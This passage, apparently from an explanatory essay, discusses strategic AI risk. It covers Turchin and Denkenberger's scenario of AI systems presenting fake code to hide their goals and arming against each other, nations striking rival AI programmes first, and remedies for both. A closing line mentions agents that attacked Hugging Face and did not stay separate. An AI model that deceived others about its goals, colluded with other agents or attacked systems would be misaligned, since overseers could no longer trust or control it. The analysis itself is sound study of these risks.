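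Rivals might arm even if their goals were compatible. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine two AI systems that both want to benefit humanity. The systems could merge or cooperate if each could verify the other's goals, perhaps by reading its code, but either could present fake code. Each would then have to prepare in case the other was lying, which could lead to a cold war.

Pruet and colleagues reach a conclusion about countries that resembles Goldstein's about sudden shifts in power. A country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but it may strike its rival's AI programme first if a small lead could suddenly become decisive. The belief that superior planning decides wars could therefore help to start one, even if that belief were false.

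Turchin and Denkenberger suggest creating so many AI systems that none has an advantage over the rest. They also mention two other remedies, a ban on advanced AI and an internationally controlled system that would stop others from becoming dangerous. Having many evenly matched systems would make it harder for any one to win by planning alone, but only if they stayed separate, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not.
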